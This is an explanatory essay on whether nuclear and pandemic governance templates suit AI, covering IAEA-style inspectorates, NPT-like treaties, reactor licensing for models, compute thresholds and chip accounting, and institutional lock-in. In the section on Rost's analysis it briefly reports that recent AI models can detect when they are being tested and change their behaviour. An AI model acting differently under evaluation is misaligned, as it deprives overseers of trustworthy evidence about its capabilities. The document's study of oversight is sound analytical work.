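# Do Nuclear and Pandemic Institutions Fit AI? The Risks of Borrowing Their Models

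## What has AI governance borrowed from nuclear and pandemic institutions?

AI governance is the effort to control the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) and share its benefits. It includes national laws, international agreements, technical standards and the rules that companies set for themselves. Very little of it is entirely new. Many of the most ambitious proposals copy institutions that states built to contain nuclear weapons, and others copy the rules that laboratories and health authorities follow for dangerous germs. A template is an older institution, rule or programme that serves as the pattern for a new one in another field. People disagree, sometimes sharply, over whether these templates suit software.

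AI governance has borrowed more from nuclear institutions than from pandemic ones. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, and judged that nuclear models dominate proposals about global catastrophe and international security. Nuclear models matter less in other areas of AI governance. The European Union's AI Act, for example, grew largely out of product-safety law.

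### How states control nuclear weapons

A nuclear weapon needs fissile material, which is uranium or plutonium that can sustain a chain reaction. Less than one per cent of natural uranium is the isotope that a bomb requires, so a state has to enrich it in large industrial plants. Plutonium has to be produced in a reactor and then chemically separated. Nearly everything else in the nuclear system depends on this bottleneck. *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* (Afina and Lewis, 2023) explains why it helps inspectors. A country that cannot get the materials cannot build the weapon, and the materials have measurable signatures, so a routine inspection can detect even tiny traces.

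The first plan for atomic energy, the Baruch Plan, went much further than anything that exists today. The United States put it to the United Nations (UN) in 1946. Under the plan, an international body would have controlled the raw materials and held a monopoly on all dangerous nuclear work. The Soviet Union refused. In 1953 President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" speech proposed a more modest agency to spread the civil uses of atomic energy, and the Vienna-based International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) was founded in 1957. The US Department of Energy describes promoting atomic energy as the agency's fundamental objective, and says its statute also gives it the power to run safeguards.

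Safeguards got their wide reach from the Nonproliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968. (Nonproliferation means stopping a dangerous capability from reaching more actors.) The text, published by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA) as *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, sets out an unequal bargain. The states that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, which were the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China, promise not to give nuclear weapons to anyone or help states without them to get them. All other members promise never to acquire such weapons and to accept IAEA safeguards on all the nuclear material in their peaceful programmes. In return, they keep an "inalienable right" to civil nuclear energy, with a claim to share in the technology. Every party also undertakes to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, but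 the treaty sets no deadline. A member may leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have put its supreme interests in jeopardy. The treaty places duties only on states, not on companies.

Safeguards work much like an audit. A state declares what nuclear material it has and where. Inspectors compare the plant's operating records with the state's reports, measure the stock, and install tamper-proof seals and cameras. Checking what a state has declared will not, by itself, reveal a plant it has kept secret. Afina and Lewis call the agency's record extraordinarily successful, except in Iraq in the late 1980s. The Additional Protocol, which states accept separately, was added later to address this weakness. According to the IAEA, it gives inspectors access to the whole fuel cycle, from uranium mines to waste sites, and lets them into other buildings on a nuclear site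 at 24 hours' notice, or as little as two hours when they are already there on another inspection.

In 2024 the IAEA applied safeguards in 190 states and carried out more than 3,000 field checks at over 1,300 sites. It concluded that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use in 75 states that had accepted the Additional Protocol. For another 61 states that had accepted it, the IAEA could draw that conclusion only about declared material, because it was still evaluating possible undeclared activity.

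The IAEA's *Safeguards legal framework* sets out different agreements for different states. Members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons accept comprehensive safeguards. The five recognised nuclear powers make "voluntary offers", under which the agency checks selected facilities. India, Israel and Pakistan, which never joined the treaty, accept safeguards only on particular items. The agency does not count warheads under any of these agreements.

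Limits on warheads come from arms control, in which rivals agree to limit weapons they hold or may build, and usually check each other's compliance. Under New START, the last such treaty between the United States and Russia, each side could deploy at most 1,550 strategic warheads and could send inspectors to the other's bases. The treaty expired in February 2026, leaving the two countries without a bilateral limit on strategic arms for the first time in decades (Lewis and Stein 2026, *(Just Like) New START is Over*). Half a year later, the Russian newspaper Kommersant reported no replacement and no talks towards one (*Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*, 2026). The Nonproliferation Treaty is still in force, but its review conference in May 2026 ended in deadlock over Iran, as the conferences of 2015 and 2022 had over other regional disputes (Goodman 2026, *The 11th NPT Review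 Conference ends with a whimper*). The nuclear system that AI governance borrows from is therefore in poor condition, at least at the diplomatic level.

### How the health rules work

International health rules are looser than nuclear ones. They assume that new diseases will keep appearing whatever governments sign, so they aim to provide early warning. The World Health Organization (WHO), a UN agency founded in 1948, collects reports of disease, issues guidance and helps to coordinate the response. Its main legal instrument is the International Health Regulations, which bind nearly every state and took their present form in 2005. A government that judges an outbreak to be a possible international emergency must tell the WHO within 24 hours. The WHO's head can then declare an emergency and recommend measures, but cannot force a state to take them. The WHO also has no standing corps of inspectors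 comparable to the IAEA's.

Biosafety levels are four grades of laboratory containment, ranging from an ordinary bench for harmless microbes to sealed suits and airlocks for viruses such as Ebola. The grade depends on the hazard of the organism and of the work. A laboratory that meets the required grade may go ahead, so the levels set conditions for the research without specifying who may do it.

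### What AI governance has to govern

Most of the proposals concern frontier models, the AI models at or near the highest general capability of their time, though Hatz, following earlier work, uses "frontier AI" for highly capable models that could pose a severe risk to public safety. A developer makes a frontier model by running enormous quantities of text and other data through a computer program, which adjusts billions of internal numbers until the model performs well. These numbers, called the model weights, are stored in a file, and anyone who has the file can run the model.

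Compute is the computing power used to train or run a model, measured in arithmetic operations. Training a frontier model takes huge amounts of it, in data centres full of specialised chips, while running a finished copy takes far less. Compute is therefore the part of AI most like a scarce physical material, and several laws and proposals use a compute threshold, a number of training operations above which a legal duty applies.

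Some developers keep their weights secret and sell access over the internet. Others release open-weight models, which anyone can download. They cannot recall these models, because copies may be on machines anywhere in the world.

Private companies do nearly all of this work. In late 2026 the strongest public models come from the American companies Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and the best open-weight models, which are some months behind, come from Chinese companies. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, compares the heads of such companies with an American president, who alone can order a nuclear launch, because in each case one person makes decisions that could eventually harm millions of people. Gibbons notes that a missile kills within half an hour, whereas harm from an AI model comes later, when other people use the model maliciously.

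### The borrowings

The best-known borrowing came from OpenAI, whose leaders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever published *Governance of superintelligence* on 22 May 2023. They expected that the world would eventually need "something like an IAEA" for projects to build superintelligence, their word for future AI far more capable than a human-level system. An international authority would oversee any project above a threshold of capability, or of resources such as compute. It could inspect systems, require audits, test for compliance with safety standards, restrict deployment and set security requirements. They thought that tracking compute and energy use might make this workable. They suggested that companies would first adopt parts of the scheme voluntarily, individual countries might then make them law, and the agency would come later. Models below the threshold, including open-source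 ones, would not need licences or audits. OpenAI also wanted to leave questions such as what an AI may say to each country rather than the agency.

Treaty-makers' tools have attracted academics more than companies. Hatz describes a 2024 proposal by Emery-Xu and colleagues for an "NPT+", which would allow a limited spread of advanced AI and combine it with norms of use and a way of sharing the benefits. Emery-Xu and colleagues also revisit international control, the idea behind the Baruch Plan, and admit how much sovereignty states would have to give up. O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace", also from 2024 and named after Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" speech, proposes that participating states regulate frontier development at home, share the benefits broadly, and together withhold essential inputs, above all advanced chips, from states that stay out. This last measure closely resembles the Nonproliferation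 Treaty, which forbids its members to supply fissile material, or the equipment to make it, to a non-nuclear state that has not put the material under safeguards.

Those borrowings all aim at restraint, but the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs, serves as a model for speeding up. In its 2024 report, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race for artificial general intelligence, AI with roughly human abilities across the board. In February 2025 the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". Gibbons cites both as signs of how common the comparison has become in Washington. A concentrated state effort to reach one technical goal as fast as possible is in tension with an inspectorate that would limit the pace, although both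 ideas come from the same history and sometimes appeal to the same people.

AI governance has also borrowed ideas for domestic regulation from civil nuclear power. The burden is on a reactor operator to show the regulator that the plant is safe. In 2024, Wasil, Clymer and colleagues proposed applying this principle to AI as "affirmative safety", which would require developers to demonstrate that their work keeps certain risks below limits set in advance. Trout studied in the same year how the rules on liability and insurance for nuclear accidents might apply to AI catastrophes. Hatz finds this part of the literature fairly optimistic.

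In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out "AI Safety Levels" loosely modelled on laboratory biosafety levels. As a model's dangerous capabilities grow, the company is supposed to apply stricter security and stricter limits on use. No treaty or agency backed the policy. Anthropic wrote the levels for itself and decides which level each of its models reaches.

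Outbreak reporting is the weakest example on the list. The nearest recent case is a speech by the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, at an AI safety summit in Barbados on 23 November 2026. He asked governments to develop a multilateral framework for AI risks within a year. According to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026), he argued that greater openness about serious incidents and near misses would let countries learn from one another. The health regulations rest on the same reasoning, but airlines and nuclear plants also learn from accidents this way, and Ortega's 2025 proposal for AI incident reporting, which Hatz reviews, drew on those two industries.

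| Template | What it was made for | AI version | Proposer and date |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Atomic Energy Agency | Fissile material in civil programmes | International authority to inspect and audit the most powerful AI projects | OpenAI, 2023 |
| Nonproliferation Treaty | Spread of nuclear weapons to more states | "NPT+"; "Chips for Peace" | Emery-Xu and colleagues, 2024; O'Keefe, 2024 |
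| Manhattan Project | Building the first atomic bombs | State programme to reach artificial general intelligence first | US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, 2024 |
| Reactor licensing | Accidents at nuclear plants | Developer must show that risks stay below set limits | Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024 |
| Biosafety levels | Laboratory work on dangerous organisms | AI Safety Levels | Anthropic, 2023 |
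| Outbreak reporting | Disease that crosses borders | Openness about serious incidents and near misses | Guterres, 2026 |

The international rows of this table remain proposals. As of December 2026, AI has no world inspectorate and no nonproliferation treaty. Nuclear language is still in use, though. In Lrytas' *Kandidatė į JT vadoves* (2026), Ivonne A-Baki, a candidate to succeed Guterres, called in September for the world to regulate AI in the same way as nuclear weapons. That same month, President Trump gathered top executives to sign an agreement that, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026), relied mainly on self-regulation.

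### The dispute

Critics such as Afina and Lewis argue that nuclear control works because nobody can make a bomb without rare materials that inspectors can detect. AI is general-purpose software in wide and growing civilian use, and they think it is difficult or impossible to contain, especially as open-source AI spreads. In 2023 they also saw no hard scientific evidence of a catastrophic risk from AI, and feared that talk of one was drawing attention away from harms already under way. In Lenta.ru's *Возможность создания аналога МАГАТЭ в сфере ИИ оценили* (2026), Vadim Kozyulin of Russia's Diplomatic Academy likewise thinks an atomic-style agency for AI is unlikely because the technology's spread is too hard to control. Other objections that Hatz collects are that private companies dominate AI, that it advances quickly while institutions move slowly, and that there has been no shared shock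 comparable to Hiroshima. Gibbons quotes two experts who see nothing in the nuclear world comparable to the public release of a powerful model that anyone can use and improve. If these critics are right, a government that copies the nuclear model could spend years building controls that don't suit AI.

Defenders answer that hardly anyone proposes a straight copy. OpenAI wrote of "something like" the IAEA, and many of the scholars Hatz reviewed would combine single functions from several institutions. AI also has physical inputs that can be controlled. Baker, who studied how nuclear inspectors succeeded and failed, argued in 2023 that checking an AI treaty might be no harder than checking nuclear ones, if the effort focuses on chips and governments prepare the methods early. Sastry and colleagues concede that chips are harder to detect than uranium and that releasing model weights has no exact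 nuclear equivalent, but they keep the logic of controlling an input. Hatz argues more broadly that, even if the two technologies are not alike, nuclear history gives people a vocabulary for thinking about rivalry between great powers, shows that statesmen once took very radical plans seriously, and includes failures, such as the Baruch Plan, from which negotiators can learn even if no part of the IAEA carries over to AI.

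## What does it mean for a borrowed model to fit badly?

A misfit is a template's failure in a new field because its tools depend on features that the new field lacks. Critics sometimes treat the point as settled once they have shown how little AI resembles uranium. Getting from "AI is different" to "governments should not use this tool" takes four claims, though:

1. The tool works in its home field because of some feature, F.
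2. AI lacks F.
3. Nothing in AI can take the place of F.
4. Adopting the tool anyway would do harm that is hard to undo.

Anyone who argues that a borrowed model fits badly has to make the case for each tool separately. An argument against on-site inspection, for example, may not apply to export controls. Someone who accepts everything except the claim about lasting harm could reasonably favour a trial, since a mistake would be easy to correct.

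### What a list of differences proves

The standard list of differences between AI and nuclear weapons comes from a 2023 critique by Afina and Lewis for the London think tank Chatham House. They point out that nuclear weapons posed a known and quantifiable danger from early on, and that fear of nuclear war drove states to create the IAEA and the Nonproliferation Treaty. By contrast, companies increasingly design AI for mass use, which Afina and Lewis say makes it "the very opposite of nuclear weapons". Later writers have added to the list. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) compares AI with earlier arms control on eight dimensions and stresses that the economic incentive to develop nuclear weapons was weak, while AI promises both commercial and military gains.

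| What nuclear control relies on | How AI differs | What the difference leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Rare materials that no bomb can do without | AI is mostly software, and copies spread | Whether scarce chips could do the same job |
| Traces that inspectors can measure | Software gives off no such trace | Whether inspectors could watch data centres instead |
| A narrow military product | AI has uses throughout the economy | Whether rules could cover only the most dangerous models |
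| A danger that the world saw at Hiroshima | Experts dispute the catastrophic risk | Whether states could agree without a disaster |
| Weak commercial pressure to build weapons | Companies expect large profits | Whether a share of the benefits could buy restraint |

The middle column supports only the claim that AI lacks F. Most of the disagreement is in the right-hand column, and a list of differences can't settle it. Afina and Lewis grant that training can require heavy investment and supercomputers. They set this aside because AI's applications are widespread, but the wide use of finished models is weak evidence of whether an inspector could find the places where companies train them. Baker's argument that chips could make it possible to check compliance with an AI treaty starts from this distinction between training models and using them.

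A difference between nuclear control and AI matters only if the borrowed tool depends on it. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026) pairs nuclear inspections with audits of software repositories, and accounting for fissile material with a log of access and use. Accounting works on plutonium because whatever a thief removes is missing from the store. Copying a file of model weights leaves the original in place, so there is no shortfall to detect, and a log records the copying only if it happens on a system that keeps the log. The paper also lists weaknesses in the nuclear system, such as the difficulty of finding secret programmes and North Korea's withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003. Those are faults in nuclear control itself, and they would need fixing even if the model fitted AI perfectly.

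Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, comes closer to a full argument. Rost rated six governance arrangements against six criteria and judged the IAEA strong on accountability because its inspectors can count centrifuges and measure isotopes without being as capable as the people they inspect. Tests of an AI model can reveal a capability, but they cannot prove that the model lacks one, and recent models can detect a test and change their behaviour. Rost concludes that an "IAEA for AI" would have to solve this problem, or it would copy the IAEA's form without what made its findings trustworthy.

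This identifies F and gives a good reason to think that AI lacks it, at least for an agency that inspects capabilities. An agency that counted chips would be back to checking physical objects. (The ratings are one person's judgement, as Rost acknowledges.)

### What a comparison can do besides supply a template

Many people who compare AI with nuclear technology have no particular tool in mind. Hatz reviewed 43 works that were mainly about AI risk or governance and drew explicitly on nuclear experience. To find them, Hatz searched two academic databases, a preprint archive and the web for English-language writing that paired AI with terms such as "arms control" and "Atoms for Peace", then followed up the reference lists. Hatz sorted the works into four problem areas: the early handling of a transformative technology, strategy between rival powers, international institutions and agreements,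 and domestic safety regulation.

Much of this work supports Hatz's point that the comparison can help even where the technologies differ. Some authors take concepts from nuclear history. Stafford and colleagues combined the logic of an arms race with that of a patent race, and found that investment in safety can sometimes raise the danger because it encourages developers to deploy less mature systems sooner. Others take warnings. Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that the Soviet Union saw the Baruch Plan as a way to cement American dominance, and that an AI plan that locks in one country's lead will look just as unfair to its rivals. Nuclear history also provides a precedent for ambitious proposals. The physicist Niels Bohr proposed international control of atomic energy to Churchill and Roosevelt, which makes it easier today to discuss ideas such as an international monopoly on compute.

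This is a good reply to critics who think the comparison is worthless, but it barely answers those who object only to direct copying, because Hatz largely agrees with them. Hatz reports that scholars consistently find the IAEA unsuitable for straight replication, and counts learning that a nuclear policy would not transfer as one of the comparison's benefits. The 43 works in the review are also a poor guide to how often the comparison misleads, because of how they were selected. Hatz left out works that discussed the analogy without engaging closely with a nuclear case, and works that made no recommendations. Those rules are sensible for a review of lessons, but they tend to exclude people who think there are few lessons to learn.

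A borrowed model could mislead even if nobody copied an institution. Matthijs Maas's *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors*, published by the Institute for Law & AI, collects 55 analogies for AI and traces how such comparisons affect policy at five stages: what inventors build, which effects researchers study, which problems reach the agenda, how policymakers frame their options, and how legislators and courts apply the law. An official who thinks of AI as a product will turn to product-safety rules, while one who thinks of it as a strategic asset like nuclear weapons will worry about arms races and proliferation. The American military treated the internet as "cyberspace", a domain of conflict like land or sea, and this contributed to the creation of US Cyber Command.

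In a 2011 study that Maas cites, most people recommended law-and-order measures against crime whether they had read about it as a "beast" or a "virus", but the majority was smaller in the "virus" group, which gave more weight to public-health measures. The nuclear comparison probably has a similar effect, tilting policy towards rivalry between states without requiring any particular institution.

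Maas advises officials against looking for the one correct analogy, since each suits some purposes and hides something. In practice, people settle on one because it's convenient. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) relies on the nuclear case partly because AI researchers already share intuitions about deterrence, and sets aside chemical weapons and telecommunications to keep its argument coherent. That is reasonable in a short paper about military AI, but a ministry designing a regulator would need to consider the other cases too. *Today's AI Threat*, from CISAC, Stanford University's centre for international security, objects that comparing AI to nuclear war encourages all-or-nothing thinking. It recommends nuclear winter as a better comparison because the disruption would be uncertain and cascading, though this is still a nuclear analogy.

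### How a poor choice becomes hard to reverse

The claim about lasting harm depends on lock-in, in which an early institutional choice becomes hard to reverse, even after people see that it was wrong. *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* (Pierson, 2000) gives the standard account, in which each step in one direction makes another more likely because switching to an alternative keeps getting harder.

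Pierson illustrates the idea with an urn that holds one red ball and one black. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats. If the first ball is red, the chance of red on the next draw rises from 1/2 to 2/3, and after two reds it is 3/4. Once the urn holds 100 balls, a single draw shifts the share of red by less than one percentage point. The final mix could be almost anything, and the early draws largely decide it.

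Suppose a government sets up an AI inspectorate on the nuclear pattern, with powers over any model above a compute threshold. It first writes a legal definition, which companies, courts and perhaps other countries begin to rely on. Maas warns of "governance misspecification", in which a rule targets a proxy for the real concern and later technology weakens the link between them. American export controls of the 1990s made this mistake by setting thresholds for "high-performance computers" that assumed far too little technological change. The government then pays for expensive buildings and equipment, and once that money is spent, carrying on costs less than starting again elsewhere.

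Then the inspectorate trains its staff, who get better at running this system and have less reason to want another. Companies hire people to deal with the inspectors. Groups that benefit from the arrangement, such as firms that sell compliance services and developers that have already paid to comply, will defend it. Pierson adds that people with public authority can use it to change the rules in their own favour, so a small early advantage can grow. Politicians have little reason to intervene, because the costs of switching come immediately and the benefits come after the next election.

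An institution may survive because it works, so survival alone doesn't prove lock-in. Better evidence would be that officials came to prefer an alternative that had been affordable at the start, but rejected it because switching would cost too much. Failed attempts to amend the law, and a record of who lobbied against them, would also help.

Some economists doubt that lock-in matters much. Liebowitz and Margolis argue that an error nobody could have foreseen is not really an inefficiency. They add that markets usually prevent avoidable errors, because investors can profit from backing whatever will be better in the long run. Pierson replies that nobody can raise venture capital for a better political institution, but allows that governments can sometimes force a switch. Britain's government did so with the metric system, where the main difficulty was getting everyone to move at once.

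There is still little evidence that early AI rules are hard to repeal. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) argues that early governance choices leave durable traces in later models, and cites Chinese models that refuse politically sensitive requests in line with national content rules. These refusals suggest that a rule can shape a product, but they don't show that the rule is hard to repeal. In several cases that Rost describes, AI rules have so far been rather easy to weaken or undo. A US executive order revoked federal AI safety requirements in January 2025, the EU has deferred key obligations under its AI Act, and Britain's AI Safety Institute changed its name and narrowed its mission within 15 months. But the American and British examples rested on executive decisions, which are about the easiest kind to reverse, and a treaty with its own agency would be harder to change.

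Legislators can also guard against lock-in. A sunset clause ends a law on a fixed date unless they renew it, so inaction removes the rule instead of preserving it. A revision clause requires them to review the law at set intervals. Afina and Lewis admire the International Telecommunication Union because its members regularly revise its rules at a world radio conference. But permanence is sometimes the aim, because a country will give up more if it believes that its rival's promise will last. An expiry date also removes good limits as readily as bad ones, and the limits in New START lapsed this way.

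### A reactor licence for a model that changes every month

Reactor licensing is a useful test of all four claims. For example, a government might require a nuclear-style licence for a frontier model that its developer updates every month.

For reactor licensing, F is a catalogue of possible accidents that is complete enough for engineers to check a change to the plant against it. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates American reactors, can license one for up to 40 years, and its notice *Renewing Nuclear Power Plant Operating Licenses* (2024) allows any number of renewals of up to 20 years each. Operators alter their plants during that time, so licensing doesn't depend on the reactor staying the same. Under the federal regulation *Changes, tests, and experiments*, an operator may make a change without asking the NRC first, unless it would affect the technical specifications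 in the licence or meet any of eight criteria. One criterion is a more than minimal increase in the frequency of an accident that the plant's safety report has already evaluated. Another is the possibility of an accident of a different type from any in the report. The operator keeps a written justification and reports such changes at least every two years.

AI developers have nothing that thorough. An update can change a model's behaviour in unintended ways, and testing cannot show that a dangerous capability is absent. The criterion about new types of accident would then apply to nearly every substantial update or, if developers could judge their own cases generously, to almost none. A strict reading would make review very slow. *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation* (Longstreth, Saunders and colleagues, 2026) reports that the average wait for a reactor construction permit rose from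 13 months in 1966 to 37 months in 1970. Those permits covered whole plants, so reviewing one update should be quicker. Still, by the end of a 13-month review, the developer would be 13 versions further on, and the review would have delayed repairs along with other changes.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a partial substitute for F. It lets makers of AI medical devices submit a plan that sets out which future changes are acceptable and which will trigger a new review. Rost considers this the standout feature of the FDA's system. An AI developer could likewise agree on a set of tests with a regulator and need approval only when an update crossed a limit. However, the FDA's experience comes from narrow devices. It had authorised more than 1,250 by early 2025, none using generative AI. So the claim that nothing can stand in for F looks wrong for minor updates but remains unsettled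 for major ones.

Poorly fitting rules can do lasting harm, and nuclear regulation has its own history of them. The basic design of the light-water reactor, which uses ordinary water as its coolant, dates from the early days of nuclear power, according to the National Academies' *Laying the Foundation for New and Advanced Nuclear Reactors* (2023). Pierson lists its dominance in the United States among the familiar, and sometimes contested, examples of path dependence. Congress did not direct the NRC to develop a licensing route that favoured no single technology until 2019, 44 years after the agency was founded. In April 2026 the NRC proposed another route for microreactors, which Canary Media's *Top US nuclear regulator is rewriting its rules* describes as producing 20 megawatts or less, about a sixtieth of the output of a large modern plant. Rules made for large water-cooled reactors fit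 other reactors badly, so they are unlikely to fit software any better.

The same history shows that regulators can change course. Longstreth and colleagues recount one reform after another, with more than 25 sets of rules now under revision. Even budgets can shrink. Congress increased the NRC's budget by two-thirds in the 2000s to handle an expected wave of applications, and the agency downsized when the wave never came. But Longstreth and colleagues also warn that a reform can slow everyone down for years while staff and companies learn the new system. The American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear power's new rule book* (2026) says that the current rush of changes is overwhelming the regulator and could unsettle investors. A bad licensing rule for AI would probably be reversible too, but the delay would matter more, because a rule that took five years to replace would have governed 60 versions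 of the model.

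## Is computing power to AI what uranium and plutonium are to bombs?

Nearly every nuclear control depends on a rare ingredient that inspectors can measure, and software doesn't contain one. Supporters of compute governance, the regulation of AI through the chips that train and run it, think computing power can take that ingredient's place. Hatz notes that several proposals focus on the supply chain for advanced chips, as nuclear policy focuses on fissile material. This approach would work only if inspectors could measure compute and a given amount of it corresponded to a given danger. Compute is fairly easy to measure, but the amount used is a poor guide to how dangerous a system is.

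### How inspectors connect kilograms to a bomb

Inspectors check nuclear material by a kind of bookkeeping called material accountancy. The operator divides a plant into areas and keeps an account for each. If an area starts the year with 100 kilograms of plutonium, receives 20 and ships out 30, it should hold 90 at the end. Inspectors who find only 88 have to work out whether the scales were a little off or somebody took two kilograms. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes most of the measuring as simple. Inspectors count items, check their dimensions and tip cans to test their weight. They use radiation detectors and laboratory samples to catch subtler tricks, such as taking a little material from many cans. They also use seals and cameras to confirm that containers haven't been opened, so they don't have to measure everything again.

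To decide whether a shortfall matters, the agency uses a benchmark called the significant quantity. The IAEA's safeguards glossary defines this as roughly the amount of material at which inspectors can no longer rule out that someone could make a bomb. It is 8 kilograms for plutonium. For highly enriched uranium, which is at least 20 per cent uranium-235, it is 25 kilograms of that isotope. For less enriched uranium, which needs more work before it can be used in a weapon, it is 75 kilograms of the isotope. These amounts allow for material that a bomb-maker would lose in processing, so they differ from the critical mass, the minimum that can sustain a chain reaction.

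The benchmark also helps to determine how often inspectors visit. They aim to detect the loss of one significant quantity before anyone could turn it into a weapon, whether a thief takes it all at once or a little at a time. The glossary estimates that converting plutonium metal into bomb components would take seven to ten days, compared with one to three months for plutonium in spent reactor fuel and three to twelve months for low-enriched uranium. Baker reports that inspections typically happen every one, three or twelve months, depending on the material, and that the agency aims for a 90 per cent chance of detecting a diversion of the most sensitive materials.

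Experts dispute these figures. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, points out that the US Department of Energy uses 4 kilograms for plutonium because it makes different assumptions about the adversary. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* repeats an earlier call to cut the figures for plutonium and highly enriched uranium by a factor of about eight. According to Moore, halving the plutonium figure would require about twice as many inspections from an agency already short of money, so any change becomes a political fight. The uranium figures date from the agency's first safeguards glossary, in 1980. If they are too high, the error stays the same from year to year, because uranium's explosive properties don't change.

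### The case for counting chips

Sastry and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, argued that compute is easier to regulate than the other inputs to AI because officials can detect it, count it and keep people from getting it, and because few firms make it. They estimated that AI chips for data centres made up less than 1 per cent of the high-end chips produced in 2022, and less than one in 400,000 of all chips, so a rule could cover them without affecting phones and laptops. Parts of the supply chain are also more concentrated than the nuclear one. Some steps in making advanced chips depend on a single company, whereas each of the dual-use goods that nuclear suppliers control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

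This concentration has lasted. Barnett, in *The Closing Window* (2026), finds that a small number of factories still make virtually all high-end AI chips, and that relatively few large data centres hold most of the world's AI computing capacity. According to *Trends in AI* (2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI, the largest known data centre is SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis. Its capacity is equivalent to 1.5 million H100s, an Nvidia chip that analysts use as a unit of measurement. The largest centres are approaching a gigawatt of power, enough for roughly a million American homes. A centre of that size takes about two years to build and would be hard to hide. Horowitz and Kahn, in AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), still deny that chips are equivalent to plutonium, partly because smugglers have moved so many of them.

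Baker asks whether states could check an agreement on AI chips at all. Baker lists the objections that states raised when they negotiated nuclear inspections, including the risk to secrets, the cost and the lack of legal precedent, and considers whether each would be worse for AI. Baker concludes that, with enough preparation, the main ones would be no worse, because states have accepted something at least as difficult in a nuclear agreement that worked. For example, governments may not want to reveal where their data centres are, but nearly all states have disclosed the sites of their nuclear energy plants, and the United States and the Soviet Union even told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were.

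Inspectors would account for chips much as they account for nuclear items. They would also check that each chip had a working mechanism, such as a tamper-evident activity log, to show whether its owner had followed the rules. Baker roughly estimates that the direct cost of these inspections would be no higher than what states already accept for nonproliferation. The IAEA's verification budget was about $150 million in 2022.

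Baker calls the preparations "tall orders". Engineers would need to develop mechanisms that protect the owner's secrets at an acceptable price, and governments would need to start with a modest inspection system that they could expand quickly. The argument covers only training that uses very large numbers of specialised chips, and it fails if developers can use ordinary chips instead. In an important footnote, Baker adds that any compute threshold should ideally change as training becomes more efficient. Baker did most of the research as a contractor for OpenAI's policy team, though the report doesn't speak for the company.

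Sastry and colleagues devoted an appendix to the uranium comparison and acknowledged its limits. Many nuclear inspection methods rely on matching radiation to the known properties of uranium and plutonium, but chips emit no such radiation. They also expected progress in hardware and software to weaken many compute rules over time. Evidence since early 2024 has made both this concern and their concern about the release of model weights more pressing.

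### Training does not use up the chips

A chip can start training another model the same day it finishes one, whereas plutonium put into a bomb permanently leaves the stockpile. An inspector who counts chips therefore learns how fast their owner can compute, but a legal threshold is set as a total amount of computation. To check whether the threshold has been crossed, the inspector also needs to know how long the chips ran and what they were doing.

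A larger site can finish the same training run much faster. Sastry and colleagues assume that an H100 can perform 990 trillion operations a second at peak, and that a training run achieves about 30 per cent of that. At that rate, 1,000 H100s would take about 13 months to perform 10²⁵ operations (a one followed by 25 zeros), and 10,000 would take 39 days. A data centre with the capacity of Colossus 2 would take about six hours.

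Centrifuges, like AI chips, are reusable, so nuclear inspectors already face a similar problem. Sastry and colleagues suggest that an AI chip is more like a centrifuge than like uranium, and a data centre more like an enrichment plant. Nuclear experts use a country's enrichment capacity to estimate its "breakout time", the least time it would need to produce enough material for one weapon. A chip count would support the same kind of estimate, so the chips' durability is not a serious objection to counting them.

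The comparison between a data centre and an enrichment plant fails when it comes to inspection. Inspectors can weigh the uranium that enters and leaves an enrichment plant, but a data centre takes in data and produces a file, which they cannot weigh. The evidence therefore has to come from records of the computing itself, and owners will worry about what else those records would reveal.

### The same capability needs less compute each year

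A compute threshold is the closest thing AI has to a significant quantity. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) lists the EU's AI Act and rules on outbound investment among the measures that use training compute thresholds. The AI Act sets its threshold at 10²⁵ operations. The American executive order of 2023, which is no longer in force, required reports on models above 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ if developers had trained them on biological sequence data. The biological threshold was lower because a specialised model can be dangerous at a much smaller size. The IAEA similarly has a separate figure for each material. AlphaFold 2, which predicts protein shapes better than people can, took less than 10²³ operations to train.

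*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) defends compute as a practical stand-in for danger, though few people think it measures danger directly. Compute is an objective measure that regulators can apply early, while tests for dangerous capabilities can miss failures that nobody thought to test for. But a given capability requires less and less compute as developers find better training methods and data. Researchers call this algorithmic progress, and they disagree widely about its speed.

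Several estimates of algorithmic progress cluster around three- or fourfold a year. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found that the price of reaching a given score on various tests had been falling five- to tenfold a year. After removing the effects of cheaper hardware and competition between companies, they put algorithmic progress at around threefold a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) cites that figure alongside a guess of fourfold by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

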